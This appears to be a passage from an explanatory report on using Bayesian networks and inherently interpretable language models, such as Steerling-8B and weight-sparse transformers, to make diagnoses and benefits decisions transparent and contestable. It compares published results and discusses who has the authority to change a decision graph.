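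In the table, percentages are the share of cases in which the top diagnosis was correct. The other numbers are F1 scores (maximum 1) for judging which of two facts better supports an outcome.

| System | Tested by | Source of the network's probabilities | Comparison without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes, simulated patients | Kesmen and colleagues | About a million simulated records | 60% | 82% |
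| MoBayes, cases based on medical exams | Kesmen and colleagues | Language model | 80% | 70% |
| BIRD | Feng and colleagues | Language model | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| ANCHOR | Qiu and colleagues | Language model | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| ProbMedTOD with Qwen3 8B (small) | Saley and colleagues | Language model | 37% | 48% |
| ProbMedTOD with Gemini 3.8 Flash (larger) | Saley and colleagues | Language model | 70% | 67% |

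MoBayes did best where its probabilities came from the same source as the test patients, so some of its 22-point lead probably reflects better statistics rather than better reasoning. On the exam cases, it lost to a system of cooperating language-model agents. In another test, Kesmen and colleagues took all the probabilities from a leading language model. A cheap model combined with the network then matched the leading model's accuracy on the cases where the combination gave a diagnosis, at about a tenth of the price per token.

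The results for BIRD and ANCHOR mostly concern consistent scoring. Each method had to score two facts separately, and its scores had to match people's judgment of which fact was stronger. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 0.29, slightly worse than guessing, but got 0.54 when given both facts together. A benefits office needs consistent scores because it assesses applicants one at a time and should treat similar ones alike.

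The gains were smaller for plain decisions. With Llama 3.1, BIRD beat step-by-step reasoning by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on three data sets, but with the older Llama 2 it lost on two of the three. ANCHOR beat BIRD on all six decision tasks in its own paper, but a much larger language model did better on two of them without a Bayesian network.

In ProbMedTOD, which has the most recent evidence on strong models, the network made no clear difference. Saley and colleagues suggest that larger models already do much of this reasoning implicitly. A network may therefore improve accuracy mainly for small models, which a hospital might prefer for privacy or cost. For the strongest models, the argument for a network has to be that people can inspect and contest the reasoning.

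That argument is weaker if the language model also constructs the network. People can read such a graph, but its arrows come from the language model and may not match the law or patient data. When Saley and colleagues kept the small model but replaced the graph with one derived from a million cases, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 47% to 57%. Using probabilities from those cases as well raised it to 63%, still below Gemini alone. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model reproduced the small Asia network exactly, though it had probably seen that teaching example before. The best result for a larger insurance network was about 36 arrow changes from the correct graph.

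### What the network does not make transparent

A Glassbox system moves the opaque step from the decision to the extraction. Leonelli gives the example of a criminal case where liability depends on the defendant's state of mind. If the language model systematically misses the relevant wording, the probabilities estimated from its readings may even support the wrong conclusion, and the network's structure would not reveal the error.

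But extraction is easier to check than a whole decision. A caseworker can compare "unemployed since March" with the letter it came from, and the applicant knows whether it is true. Facts that never reach the network are a more serious problem. MoBayes ignores anything patients volunteer beyond the question it asked, and the stored calculation has no record of what was ignored. ProbMedTOD's language model can use such information, but then the network's calculation is no longer the full reason for the diagnosis. A benefits office could instead pass leftover facts to a caseworker, which would keep the calculation complete but require more human work.

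A wrong graph produces orderly but wrong calculations. Leonelli warns that officials may trust these calculations more than a bare answer from a language model because they look well documented. Learning the graph from past cases is risky, since learned graphs are often unstable. Even a stable one would describe how officials have decided cases, including any habit of refusing people who were legally entitled to the benefit. Qiu and colleagues warn that a language model's biases and hallucinated structures can carry over into the network, and they recommend human oversight and regular audits.

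Someone also needs the authority to specify and change the graph. For example, making a contribution record a condition is a legal decision. For benefits, the law settles much of this, and where it sets exact conditions, a short list of rules could replace the network's last step, so that probabilities would be needed only for uncertain facts. A bank or hospital has no such law to copy from. Leonelli leaves open how to resolve disagreements between experts and who may authorize changes.

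The same question arises without a Bayesian network. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), a language model extracts the facts, and a graph of arguments for and against each option produces the scores. Someone has to approve those arguments too. In either system, an applicant can correct a fact about herself through an ordinary appeal. If she thinks an arrow in the network or an argument in the graph is wrong, she needs a body with the power to change it for everyone.

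### Language models that are interpretable by design

A different approach is to make the language model itself more readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to pass every prediction through a layer of concepts. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

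The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 topics, tones and other attributes, each with a name people can understand. A user can see how much each concept added to a word's score, and strengthen or suppress it without retraining the model. The unknown concepts capture what the library misses and have no names.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments on smaller models, the penalty for adding the concept layer stayed small and did not grow with scale. This is good evidence that a language model can gain some interpretability with a modest loss of performance, though it doesn't show that the largest models could do the same.

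Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. The sum shows how concepts affect a word, but an ordinary deep network still determines how active each concept is. A concept's name can also be incomplete. In one of their examples, a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender. A concept named "unemployment" could similarly carry information about nationality, which would matter a great deal to a benefits office.

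Steerling-8B can also measure how much each word of the input affected the output, by masking the word and recording the change. It was trained on masked text, so these inputs resemble its training data. In the extraction step of a Glassbox system, this could show a caseworker which words led the model to record an applicant as unemployed. None of the tested systems described above used this kind of model to read the case.

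Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, try to make the computation itself readable. They force most of a model's weights to zero during training, so each artificial neuron has only a few connections and researchers can trace the small circuit that performs a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for explanations of single weights without choosing a task first. But sparser weights also make a model less capable. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such models are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they take substantially more computing power than usual to train. They are therefore still far too small to replace the language models that read applications today.

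Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A caseworker can check that text for factual errors and bad arguments, but can't rely on it to show how the model reached its answer, because standard training doesn't tie the written reasoning to the computation behind the answer, as Madsen and colleagues point out.
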